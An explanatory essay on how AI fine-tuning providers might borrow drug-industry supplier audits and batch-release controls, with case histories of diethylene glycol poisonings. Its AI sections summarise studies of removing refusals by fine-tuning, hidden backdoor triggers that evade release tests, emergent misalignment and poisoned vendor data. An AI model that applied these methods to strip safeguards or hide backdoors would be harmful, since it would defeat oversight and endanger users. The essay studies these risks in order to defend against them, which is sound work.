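# Qualifying and auditing customers and vendors in AI model customization: lessons from drug manufacturing

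## How companies customize AI models, and what can go wrong

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text using billions of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers in a long and expensive first round of training, and fine-tuning then adjusts them. Companies buy fine-tuning for fairly ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for business customers, promotes it as a way to get consistent formatting, shorter and therefore cheaper prompts, and a small model that does one task well.

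A company that runs a fine-tuning service (the provider) therefore takes in data it did not write, from customers it may barely know, and produces models that other people will use. AI companies also buy training data, labelling and software from outside vendors. Drug makers are in a similar position. They buy ingredients from suppliers, often hire contract factories, and have to decide whether each batch is fit to sell. Whether the drug industry's controls would help an AI company depends first on what happens in a fine-tuning job and what can go wrong.

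### One job, from account to use

An insurer that receives thousands of letters about claims might want a model to draft the replies. It may not need fine-tuning. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, which follows a support desk through a similar choice, advises trying an existing model first and skipping the training if that works well enough. Suppose the insurer has tried this, and the drafts have the wrong tone and miss the relevant policy clauses. It then opens an account with a provider and collects past letters, each paired with the reply that a good claims handler sent.

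The insurer does not need many examples; OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 and recommends starting with 50. OpenAI has since closed the service to new customers, but its guides still show the usual course of a job. The insurer holds some letters back for testing, uploads the rest as a file, picks a base model and a training method, and starts the job. An automated safety screen checks the file before training begins. The provider's machines then train the model on the examples in one or more passes, saving a usable copy after each. When training ends, OpenAI tests the new model for harmful output and blocks it if too many answers fail. If the model passes, the insurer receives an ID for it, and the insurer's software sends letters to that ID as it would to any other model. The weights stay on the provider's computers.

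On Tinker, a service described in Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer writes the training program and sends commands to the provider's hardware. The models available on Tinker are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and alter their parameters. The largest has a trillion parameters.

In supervised fine-tuning, each of the insurer's examples contains an instruction *s* ("you draft replies for the claims department"), a letter *u* and the reply *a* that the model should give. The training algorithm looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimizes the sum of −log p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ) over all the examples. This means it adjusts the weights so that the model becomes likely to produce the claims handlers' replies. A common shortcut, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

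Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't need example answers. The customer supplies letters and a grader, which is software that scores replies. The insurer's grader might give half a point for the correct clause and half for a correct deadline. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the system generates several replies to each letter, scores them, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes the same loop for Amazon's cloud customers. A model can learn to score well without being correct, and OpenAI tells customers to inspect the results for this. A safety check that screens the customer's file for harmful answers will find none, because the customer specifies what it wants in the grader and the file need not contain any answers.

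### Customers who want a harmful model

Fine-tuning can do harm in three very different ways. A customer may want a model that helps with wrongdoing. An honest customer may accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data. Or a vendor may supply bad data to a company that trusts it.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or fraud. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a customer could undo this training for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions, covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. OpenAI's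 screening of the training data did not stop the fine-tuning.

GPT-4 would have been a better screen, since it flagged all 100 harmful examples the researchers showed it. But the researchers also wrote 10 examples with nothing harmful in them, meant only to make the model obedient. Every screen they tried let these through, and after training on them, the share of the model's answers given the worst grade reached 87.3%.

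Testing the finished model catches such cases however innocent the data looked, but it can miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues trained another version with a backdoor. Without the phrase, 4.2% of its answers to the harmful instructions got the worst grade, compared with 63.3% when the phrase was included. A tester who did not know the phrase would have seen a model almost as safe as the original.

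These rates are now out of date, since the models and the screens both date from 2023 and OpenAI learned of the results before publication. A few months later, the same researchers wrote in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), that no existing measure could guarantee prevention.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the customer, like the insurer, has no such plans and its data is innocuous. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and the share of answers given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to about 20%, still well above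 the original 5.5%.

Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, and one version complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

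The kind of data mattered a lot. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points.

Narrow task data can still make a model less safe, so providers have reason to check it before approving it. In the *RefusalGuard* (2026) experiments, training on the same set of mathematics problems substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the model kept refusing after this training in experiments by Cao and colleagues. Training settings may explain the difference. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that larger weight adjustments per step, and fewer examples per step, tended to do more damage. The insurer's letters are narrow in subject but free-form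 in style, so this evidence alone is not enough to predict how they would affect a model's refusals.

Chance also affects the outcome. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. With the same model and data, harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds crossed the 10-point line and others did not. A provider that has approved a dataset, and even tested one model trained on it, therefore still has reason to test the next one, just as drug makers have reason to test every batch.

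The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity while it read requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138. But the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it had weakened, and a customer who only gives the model claims letters would not see this.

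The customer's own quality tests probably wouldn't show that the model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests, because refusal is not one of the target tasks. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that early fine-tuned models at Thomson Reuters, the information company, improved on the target tasks while other abilities deteriorated. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends repeating the safety tests after every harmless fine-tuning run, in each language the model will serve, including languages absent from the training data. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on English letters but has Spanish-speaking policyholders would need to test it in both languages.

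### Narrow bad data, broad bad behaviour

A model with weakened refusals complies with more harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated eradicating humanity, all in reply to prompts that were not about programming.

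When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code itself can't be the whole cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this control as defining the phenomenon. One explanation is that training on competently bad work changes the model's general picture of the kind of author it is imitating, and this affects its behaviour everywhere. In that paper's experiments, suppressing one pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. This fits the explanation, though researchers still dispute it.

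Domingues and colleagues tested for emergent misalignment in eight open-weight models, using 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. It seems right to treat emergent misalignment as real but to put little trust in any single estimate of its size.

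The insurer's archive would be a concern if it were full of polite letters that give false reasons for rejecting valid claims. A screen for violence or hate would not catch them. It is not known whether training on such letters would make a model misbehave more broadly, but researchers have produced this effect with incorrect advice in many fields. A release test made up only of harmful requests might also miss the problem, because the model can misbehave in response to ordinary questions.

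### Bad data from a vendor

A vendor may supply bad data even when the provider and the customer have done nothing wrong. The vendor may have been careless, or someone may have tampered with the data to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The paper's smaller fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern.

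Because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, inspecting a random sample is less likely to catch an attack on a larger dataset. Suppose a vendor delivers a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the buyer reads a random thousand. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is about 22%. If the same 250 were among ten million documents, the chance would be about 2.5%. The reader would also have to recognize a poisoned document when reading it.

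These experiments concern poisoned training data in general, so applying them to commercial vendors requires a small inference. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, treats tampered data as a problem of the whole AI supply chain. It calls for records of where data came from, better filtering and validation, and probably continual monitoring of model outputs.

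### Is the customer a supplier or an owner?

The drug industry gives each party a role with duties. In *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the manufacturer on whose behalf the work is done the "owner" and a party that performs manufacturing operations for an owner a "contract facility." Other parties supply the materials. The insurer's place among these roles is not obvious.

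The customer supplies the data, which is the raw material of fine-tuning. In this respect the customer resembles a supplier and the provider resembles a drug maker, which ought to check suppliers before relying on them, test what they deliver and reject bad lots. OpenAI's service fits this comparison well, since OpenAI screens the file, tests the model and can block it whatever the customer thinks.

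But the insurer also orders the product, decides what it is for and offers it to policyholders, so it resembles a drug owner that has hired a contract manufacturer. The industry's marketing tends to fit this comparison. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers custom models "you own", and Thinking Machines Lab leaves the customer in control of the training program.

The two readings call for opposite checks. If the customer is like a supplier, the provider would investigate the customer, as a drug maker investigates its suppliers. If the customer is like an owner that hires a contract factory, the customer would audit the provider and give final approval to its own model. But when a customer wants help with fraud, the second arrangement would leave final approval to the one party that wants the defect. An owner's approval is a useful safeguard when the owner stands to lose from a bad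 batch, as the insurer does and a fraudster does not. In the fraud case, the provider therefore has to check the customer, even if the customer resembles an owner.

Even when the customer is honest, each side lacks some of the knowledge it needs. The insurer can tell a good claims letter from a bad one, but it probably has no collection of harmful requests to test with and may not think to look for one. The provider has those tests but may not know who will use the model or in what language. If only one side checked the other, it would leave some of the risks in the insurer's model unchecked.

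Under the drug rules, a contract facility can also be an owner, depending on the job. FDA holds that both parties must approve or reject the work and that neither can sign away its duties by contract. Applied to fine-tuning, this would make the insurer responsible for the quality of the letters, and the provider could not excuse a dangerous model by saying it built what the insurer ordered.

Vendors are easier to classify because they are suppliers to whoever buys from them. The buyer may be the customer. If the insurer bought its example letters instead of taking them from its own files, the provider is relying on a supplier it has never heard of. The base model can also come from outside. Amazon's service fine-tunes Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as well as Amazon's own models, according to AWS's list of supported models. A provider that uses an outside model has to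 check a raw material that arrived with its refusals, and any backdoors, already in it.

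## How drug rules qualify a contractor and release a batch

Suppose a company sells a children's cough syrup but has no factory, so it hires one that also makes syrups for other companies. The factory buys an active ingredient, flavouring, bottles and glycerin (a sweet, thick liquid), and mixes the syrup in 1,000-litre batches, each enough for 10,000 small bottles. The company is the owner and the factory is the contract facility. Both must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding rules for making, testing and documenting medicines.

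The American rules for such a product are in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), or 21 CFR Part 211, published in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Most of Part 211 covers who must check what, and which records they must keep, before the next step can begin. It has no rules on details such as how long to stir a syrup.

### Choosing the factory

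The owner should check whether a factory can do the work before hiring it. Part 211 has no section on how to do this. But under section 211.22, the owner's quality unit, the staff with authority to approve or reject materials and batches, must also approve or reject whatever a contractor makes, which it can hardly do without knowing anything about the factory. In its nonbinding 2016 guidance, FDA refers owners to international guidelines that call for assessing each contractor beforehand, for example by an audit, and monitoring it afterwards.

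The European Union is more explicit. The European Commission's *Chapter 7 Outsourced Activities* (2012), part of the EU's GMP guide, makes the owner responsible for assessing the factory's legality, suitability and competence in advance. The owner should also warn the factory of any hazard the product poses to the factory's staff, premises or other products. The factory should make sure that the materials and knowledge it receives from the owner are suitable for their purpose, much as a fine-tuning provider screens a customer's data.

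Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) on batch release, an audit report should cover the factory's quality management system and all production and testing procedures relevant to the product. The owner can rely on an outside auditor, but someone must assess and approve the report in writing, and the owner should repeat the audit at intervals that depend on the risk. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on how should third party audit(s) be reflected* (2025) also allows companies that use the same active-ingredient supplier to share audit reports, though each company keeps the ultimate responsibility.

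### The quality agreement

The owner and the factory then write down who does what. FDA recommends a quality agreement, a written contract that assigns each manufacturing and quality task to one party or both. The EU requires a written contract. *Outsourced operations*, an article of a 2017 EU directive, also requires the factory to get the owner's written authorisation before subcontracting any of the work. *EU-GMP Chapter 7* reports that EMA accepts a "chain of contracts" through intermediaries, instead of a direct contract between the owner and the factory, only in exceptional cases.

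For the syrup, the agreement would settle who writes the specification for glycerin, who audits the glycerin supplier, who tests each delivery and who maintains the mixing tank. It would require the factory to report anything that went wrong in production, and it would let the owner audit the factory routinely and when the owner suspects a problem. Because the factory has other customers, the agreement should also cover what the factory must tell the owner when inspectors or those customers' auditors find bad conditions there. FDA recommends keeping this agreement separate from the commercial contract, which covers price and liability.

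FDA counts change control among the most critical parts of the agreement. Change control is the rule that a firm must report, assess and get approval for a process change before using it. If the factory wants to buy cheaper glycerin from a new supplier, the agreement should already state whether it needs the owner's approval or may go ahead without notice. FDA's list of changes to cover includes suppliers, sites, manufacturing processes, test procedures and major equipment. It also includes other products that share the syrup's production line, presumably because a newly added product could contaminate the syrup even with no change to the recipe.

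A similar rule applies inside each firm. The quality unit must approve any change to production procedures (section 211.100) and to specifications, sampling plans and tests (section 211.160). A production manager therefore cannot loosen a test to pass a batch.

### When both parties answer for a violation

FDA illustrates the ban on signing away GMP duties with five invented cases based on patterns its investigators often see. In one, the agreement makes the owner responsible for maintaining the equipment at a factory that produces an injectable drug. The owner neglects the equipment, and pipes tarnish and seals leak, but the factory keeps making the drug. The factory is in violation because it kept producing under those conditions, and the owner may be too, because it failed to oversee the work.

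In another case, a factory's batch records leave out a step in which staff add reclaimed powder. The records follow the quality agreement, but that does not excuse the factory, because they omit something staff actually did.

Two of the cases concern testing laboratories. One laboratory reports that failed samples passed. The owner's written procedure calls for an audit of every contractor every two years, but the owner has not audited this laboratory, so FDA could cite both companies. The other laboratory uses the test method in the owner's approved drug application, gets several failing results and never fully investigates them. It argues that the owner chose the method, but FDA might still hold both companies responsible.

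The last case is the hardest on the contractor. The contractor notices that the powders in a product are separating, tells the product's owner, tries to fix the equipment and concludes that the process needs a redesign. The owner refuses to approve one. The contractor keeps using the flawed process and so violates GMP, even though it found the fault and proposed the remedy. Presumably, it could have complied only by stopping production.

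When two firms are responsible for the same batch, each may assume that the other has checked it. A clear quality agreement reduces that risk, but the owner in the laboratory case had a clear audit procedure and did not follow it.

### Checking the ingredients

When the glycerin arrives, say in ten drums, the factory examines the labels and seals, gives the lot a code and puts it in quarantine. Section 211.84, listed in eCFR as *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*, requires the factory to withhold each lot from use until it has sampled and tested the material and the quality unit has released it. The tests cover identity (whether the material is glycerin), purity, strength and quality.

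A factory may rely on a supplier's certificate of analysis, the supplier's written report of its own test results, instead of testing an ingredient's purity, strength and quality itself. If it does, it must check at appropriate intervals that the supplier's results are reliable. The factory must always run at least one identity test itself, using a test specific to the ingredient if one exists.

FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* gives the reasons for this exception. Purity is a matter of degree, but a drum either contains the ingredient on its label or it does not, and using the wrong ingredient could be a serious public health hazard. The supplier may have filled or labelled the drum wrongly, or someone may have swapped the contents in transit. A supplier's good record gives some reassurance about its own mistakes, but not about what happens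 after the drums leave its premises, so FDA generally does not accept samples taken before shipment.

FDA lets the factory decide how many drums to sample, provided the plan is scientifically sound. If one of the ten drums is bad and the factory samples three at random, it has a 30% chance of sampling the bad one. It could instead mix samples from all ten and run one test, but mixing can hide a bad drum. Suppose one drum contains 0.5% diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent with a safety limit of 0.10%. When its sample is mixed with equal amounts from nine clean drums, the level falls to 0.05% and the mixture passes. FDA accepts a mixed sample only if the factory can show that the test would still detect a single bad drum.

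The factory also has to use the right test. According to FDA's *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023), an infrared test can identify glycerin but cannot detect diethylene glycol in it. The official American identity test for glycerin therefore includes gas chromatography, which can measure the contaminant down to the 0.10% limit. FDA also recommends sampling every container of such high-risk ingredients, because contamination has varied widely between containers. It issued this advice after fatal poisonings in which manufacturers had relied on suppliers' certificates.

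Many firms do not follow even the basic rule. The trade report *Testing for ethylene glycol, diethylene glycol and methanol* found that FDA's warning letters have cited inadequate testing of starting materials much more often since 2023. Some of this increase may be only because FDA is looking harder.

### Making the batch

The factory works from a master production record, the approved recipe with its instructions, tests and limits. One person prepares and signs it, and a second checks and signs it. For each batch, the factory copies the record and, as work proceeds, adds details such as the dates, the equipment, the lot and weight of each ingredient, the test results and the names of the people who carried out and checked each significant step. When one worker adds the glycerin, another verifies it, but if a machine adds it, one person is enough. Staff also test samples during production,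 for example by checking a syrup's clarity and acidity.

Afterwards the factory compares the amount it made with the amount it should have made. A thousand litres of syrup should fill 10,000 bottles of 100 ml. If the line fills 10,400, someone may have added too much water, and if it fills 9,000, some syrup is missing. Under section 211.192 in the eCFR, the firm must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if it has already shipped the batch, and must also investigate other batches that the same fault may have affected.

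If the factory later learns that a lot of glycerin was bad, it can also use the records to find every batch that contains it. All of this depends on staff recording what happened rather than what should have happened.

### Release tests and the limits of sampling

Before release, a laboratory must determine that each batch meets its final specification, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient (section 211.165). In one of the few exceptions, a firm may release short-lived radioactive drugs before sterility tests are complete. The firm must also have established how accurate, sensitive, specific and reproducible its test methods are. The quality unit must reject a batch that fails. The factory may reprocess it with the quality unit's approval, but the reprocessed syrup must meet the same standards.

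Testing a bottle of syrup uses it up, so the laboratory can test only a few. Suppose a share *p* of the bottles is bad. A bottle picked at random is good with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such bottles are all good with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one bad bottle is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of the bottles in a batch of 10,000 are bad, a laboratory that tests 20 will find at least one bad bottle only 18% of the time. To find one 95% of the time, it must test about 300. The chances are much lower for rarer defects.

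| Share of bad units | 20 tested | 100 tested | 300 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |

The table assumes random sampling from a batch much larger than the sample. As a rule of thumb, about 3/*p* tests give a 95% chance of detection. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were bad, the batch would contain 2,000 bad tablets, and the sample would include none of them about 90% of the time. The manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 tablets for a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

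Finding no bad bottles in a small sample is also weak evidence that a batch is good. If 14% of the syrup bottles were bad, a sample of 20 would still contain no bad bottles about one time in 20.

These figures assume that the test detects every bad bottle sampled. If it detects only half of them, the chance of finding a bad bottle in a sample of 300, when 1% of bottles are bad, falls from 95% to 78%. If it detects none, as with the infrared test and diethylene glycol, a larger sample does not help.

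Sampling works well when a fault affects the whole batch. If someone puts twice the proper amount of active ingredient into a well-mixed tank, every bottle will be too strong and one test will show it. Release tests are therefore much better at catching a wrong recipe than an occasional contaminated bottle.

This is why the rules cover the process as well as the product. The extreme case is a sterile injection, where one contaminated vial can do serious harm. FDA explained in a Federal Register notice that no one can practically show a whole lot is sterile without destroying every item in it. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on validating the sterilization process, gathering evidence that it works consistently, and use sterility tests as support. FDA applied the principle to drugs in general in *Guidance for Industry*, a 2008 draft that treats testing alone as inadequate to assure quality.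 It issued the final version, *Process Validation*, in 2011.

If the factory violates GMP, its syrup is legally "adulterated" even when nothing is wrong with the contents. FDA does not need direct evidence of a defect to ask a court to let it seize the syrup or to order the factory to stop the violations.

The same formula gave the 22% chance of finding a poisoned document in a sample of a vendor's data, and it also applies to testing a fine-tuned model. Every copy of the model is identical and testing does not use it up, so the tester samples requests instead of bottles, and *p* is the share of requests that produce bad behaviour. Testing 3,000 requests is much easier than testing 3,000 bottles of syrup. But a backdoor can make *p* practically zero among the requests a tester is likely to try.

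### Who signs for the batch

In the United States, after the syrup passes its tests, the factory's quality unit reviews the production records and approves or rejects the factory's work. The owner's quality unit then makes the final decision on whether to release the syrup for sale. Part 211 gives this authority to a unit and does not require a named individual to hold it.

In the EU a named individual, the Qualified Person, must certify each batch before the company can sell it. Under the European Commission's Annex 16, this person signs a certificate stating that every manufacturing stage was "in full compliance with the GMP requirements of the EU" and enters the certification in a register, which the company keeps for at least five years. If the syrup is found to be defective, investigators can look up who certified it. The company that holds the marketing authorisation, the product's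 licence for sale, remains ultimately responsible for its safety and quality over its lifetime.

The Qualified Person cannot personally watch the syrup being mixed. Annex 16 reserves a few tasks for this person, such as ensuring that the certification is recorded, and lists 21 other matters that the person must ensure but may delegate. These include completed audits, a documented supply chain, complete batch records and an evaluation of every change. If the contract factory is in the EU, its own Qualified Person confirms in writing the steps done there, and the Qualified Person who certifies the finished batch can rely on that confirmation. If the factory is outside the EU, the syrup must normally also be fully tested in the EU, unless the EU and the exporting country have an agreement that makes this unnecessary.

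The Qualified Person may certify a batch even if something unexpected happened, such as the mixer stopping for ten minutes. The syrup must still meet its registered specifications, and an investigation must conclude that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. Until the batch is certified, it stays in quarantine, kept out of saleable stock by a physical barrier or a control in the stock software.

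Naming one person makes it harder for a company to spread the blame for a bad decision. But the signature is reliable only if the audits and records behind it are, and Annex 16 says the Qualified Person will need to rely on the company's quality system. Determining whether the European arrangement lets fewer bad batches through than the American one would require evidence from practice, not just the text of the rules.

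### After the batch is sold

The manufacturer keeps part of every batch. Under section 211.170 in the eCFR, this reserve sample must be at least twice the amount needed for all the required tests, except those for sterility and fever-causing contaminants. The manufacturer generally stores it in the same kind of bottle as the marketed product until a year after the expiry date, and looks at samples from representative batches at least once a year for signs of deterioration. It must also keep samples of each lot of active ingredient. Section 211.170 does not cover inactive ingredients such as glycerin, so if someone later questions the glycerin, the manufacturer may have only the finished syrup to test.

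The firm must have a written procedure for handling all complaints, including spoken ones, such as a parent's report that the syrup smells odd. Its quality unit must review any complaint that suggests the product failed its specification. If the firm decides not to investigate, it must record the reason and the name of the person who decided. It must report serious and unexpected side effects to FDA. At least once a year, the firm must also evaluate the product's quality standards to see whether the specifications or procedures need to change. This evaluation uses complaints, recalls, investigations and the records of a representative number of batches, including rejected ones.

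The firm must keep distribution records with the lot number, the quantity and the name and address of each recipient, so that it can quickly find out where a lot went if the syrup proves dangerous and the firm needs to get it back. FDA states that it cannot force a company to recall a drug, though companies usually do so voluntarily or when FDA asks. If a company refuses, FDA can warn the public and seize the drug.

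## Diethylene glycol poisonings and reliance on suppliers' certificates

Diethylene glycol is an industrial solvent found in antifreeze and brake fluid. It is a sweet syrup that looks much like glycerin and propylene glycol, the usual bases for liquid medicines, but it destroys the kidneys. Most of its victims have been young children, who take most of the world's cough and fever syrups.

Diethylene glycol gets into medicine because it is cheap. Bogdanich and Hooker (2007) reported in *The New York Times* that Wang Guiping, a former tailor in eastern China, set up as a chemical trader. He first sold industrial-grade syrup as pharmaceutical grade, after testing it by drinking some. He then looked in a chemistry book for something cheaper and found diethylene glycol, which cost 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a ton, compared with 15,000 for pharmaceutical-grade syrup. He forged his licences and laboratory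 reports. A drug factory used the diethylene glycol in five products, and at least 18 people died in 2006.

A syrup maker can also introduce diethylene glycol by buying industrial-grade propylene glycol, which is used in detergents and paints. It is always cheaper than the pharmaceutical grade and may contain more diethylene glycol. Seven Indian executives and regulators told Reuters that some manufacturers commonly use commercial-grade ingredients in cough syrups, according to TimesLIVE's *Lax testing fuelled wave of cough syrup poisonings* (2023).

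### Forty-six barrels for Panama

In 2006 Panama's government mixed diethylene glycol into 260,000 bottles of cold medicine. Bogdanich and Hooker traced the 46 barrels back through every company that had handled them:

1. The Taixing Glycerine Factory, near the Yangtze Delta, made the syrup and issued a certificate of analysis that put its purity at 99.5%. The factory had no authorization to make pharmaceutical ingredients. Whether it ever ran the test is unclear.
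2. CNSC Fortune Way, a trading company in Beijing, translated the certificate into English and put its own name at the top instead of the factory's.
3. Rasfer International, in Barcelona, received the barrels in September 2003. It copied Fortune Way's analysis and added its own logo. Its manager said that Fortune Way had not told Rasfer who made the syrup.
4. Medicom, a Panamanian broker, bought the barrels without asking for the manufacturer's name, according to Rasfer. They sat unused for more than two years, and officials said Medicom improperly changed the expiry date.
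5. The government bought the barrels, failed to detect the poison and made the medicine.

None of the three traders tested the syrup. Every copy of the certificate included the purity figure, but the factory's name was missing from the first copy onward. A buyer who knew the name could have found out, as the reporters did, that the factory was not certified to make drug ingredients.

The traders had an ordinary commercial reason to remove the manufacturer's name, since a customer who knows it can buy direct next time. When FDA investigated an earlier poisoning in Haiti, one trader called the practice "neutralization". The profit could be small. Rasfer paid $9,900 for the Panama shipment and sold it for $11,322, a margin of about $31 a barrel.

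One clue remained in nearly all the shipping documents, which called the product "TD" glycerin. A former salesman for the factory said that TD stood for *tidai*, Chinese for "substitute". The Tico Times' *China blames Panamanian importer for poison medicine* (2007) reports that a Chinese deputy minister accused the importer of presenting the product as suitable for medicine and extending its shelf life from one year to four. He also said emails showed Rasfer knew that China did not authorize TD glycerin for medicines. Even if he was right, the factory's certificate was false. Chinese regulators tested a batch of the factory's glycerin and found no glycerin in it.

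### Outbreaks from 1937 to 2025

In the first well-known outbreak, in 1937, an American elixir contained diethylene glycol as its solvent, and no false label was involved. The deaths led Congress to require evidence that a drug is safe before it goes on sale. In the later outbreaks listed here, the poison arrived in an ingredient that the manufacturer believed, or said it believed, was something else.

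| Date | Place | Ingredient affected | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | United States | None mislabelled | 107 |
| 1995–96 | Haiti | Glycerin | At least 80 to 88 |
| 2006 | Panama | Glycerin | 78 to 365 |
| 2022–23 | At least seven countries, including Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan | Mainly propylene glycol | More than 300 |
| 2025 | India (Coldrif) | Propylene glycol | At least 24 to 26 |

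These counts are rough. In Panama, families had reported 365 deaths by May 2007, of which investigators had confirmed 100, while Pew Charitable Trusts' *Case Studies* (2014) gives 78. The Haitian figure of 88 covers only children whom doctors remembered or whose hospital records survived. A joint report by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN drugs and crime office counts at least 25 incidents of contaminated inactive ingredients and more than 1,300 deaths over 90 years, according to Odisha Bytes' *WHO, UNDOC Release Landmark Report On Contaminated Medicines*. That total is probably too low, since a doctor who investigated a Bangladeshi outbreak in the early 1990s thought that it alone must have killed thousands.

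FDA noted that the certificates syrup makers relied on in the outbreaks from Haiti to Panama were often copies on a distributor's letterhead. The 2022 outbreak followed a similar pattern.

### Coldrif

In the late summer of 2025, young children in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh began dying of kidney failure after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup made by Sresan Pharmaceuticals in Tamil Nadu. On 3 October, a Tamil Nadu government laboratory reported that batch SR-13 contained 48.6% diethylene glycol by weight per volume, according to South First's *‘Leaking equipment and non-pharma materials’* (2025). That is nearly 500 times the limit, and a 5 ml spoonful contains about 2.4 grams of the poison. Prosecutors cite a slightly lower measurement, 46.28%, in the Madhya Pradesh High Court's *Dr. Praveen Soni Versus The State of Madhya Pradesh* (2026).

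The paperwork may have been genuine this time. *Safety lapses, weak oversight* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in the Kathmandu Post, traced the solvent that Sresan told inspectors it had used. A South Korean manufacturer, SK picglobal, exported propylene glycol to an Indian distributor in a sealed 215 kg barrel. The distributor sold it to Jinkushal Aroma, a small company that makes fragrance blends for detergents. Jinkushal's owner broke the seals, repackaged the solvent and sold some of it to a chemicals dealer, Sunrise Biotech, which delivered 50 kg to Sresan the same day in two containers without tamper-proof seals. Neither Jinkushal nor Sunrise had a licence to handle pharmaceutical ingredients, and both owners said they did not know the solvent would go into medicine.

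The two traders gave investigators a certificate of analysis for the solvent. Reuters showed a copy to SK picglobal, which said it appeared authentic. If so, the certificate described what was in the Korean barrel but not what was in the two containers. Reuters could not establish how the contamination occurred or who was responsible, and both traders denied handling diethylene glycol.

A syrup maker that checks only the certificate therefore cannot tell a good delivery from a bad one. Wang's certificates were forgeries, the Panama certificate was false when the factory issued it, and the Coldrif certificate may have accurately described a barrel that someone later opened. All of them would look like the certificate for a good lot, so the American rules require the manufacturer to run its own identity test.

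A company that buys training data can easily close one of these gaps. If the vendor supplies a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters it, the buyer can confirm that it received the same file the vendor checked, which is impossible with a drum. But a hash does not help if the vendor's report was wrong from the start, a possibility that also matters for the disputed security certificates of some AI vendors. The data buyer is also worse off because poisoned data can take forms that nobody has thought to test for, whereas a syrup maker knows which poison to look for and has a reliable test for it.

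### What inspectors found at Sresan

Tamil Nadu's inspectors visited the factory on 1 October, after the deaths, and recorded 39 critical and 325 major violations. South First lists unhygienic conditions, leaking equipment and raw materials that were not of pharmaceutical grade. The inspectors' report also mentioned falsified data, though it did not link the violations directly to the deaths. The inspectors also sampled four other Sresan syrups, all of which met the standard, so testing only those four would have revealed no problem with the product.

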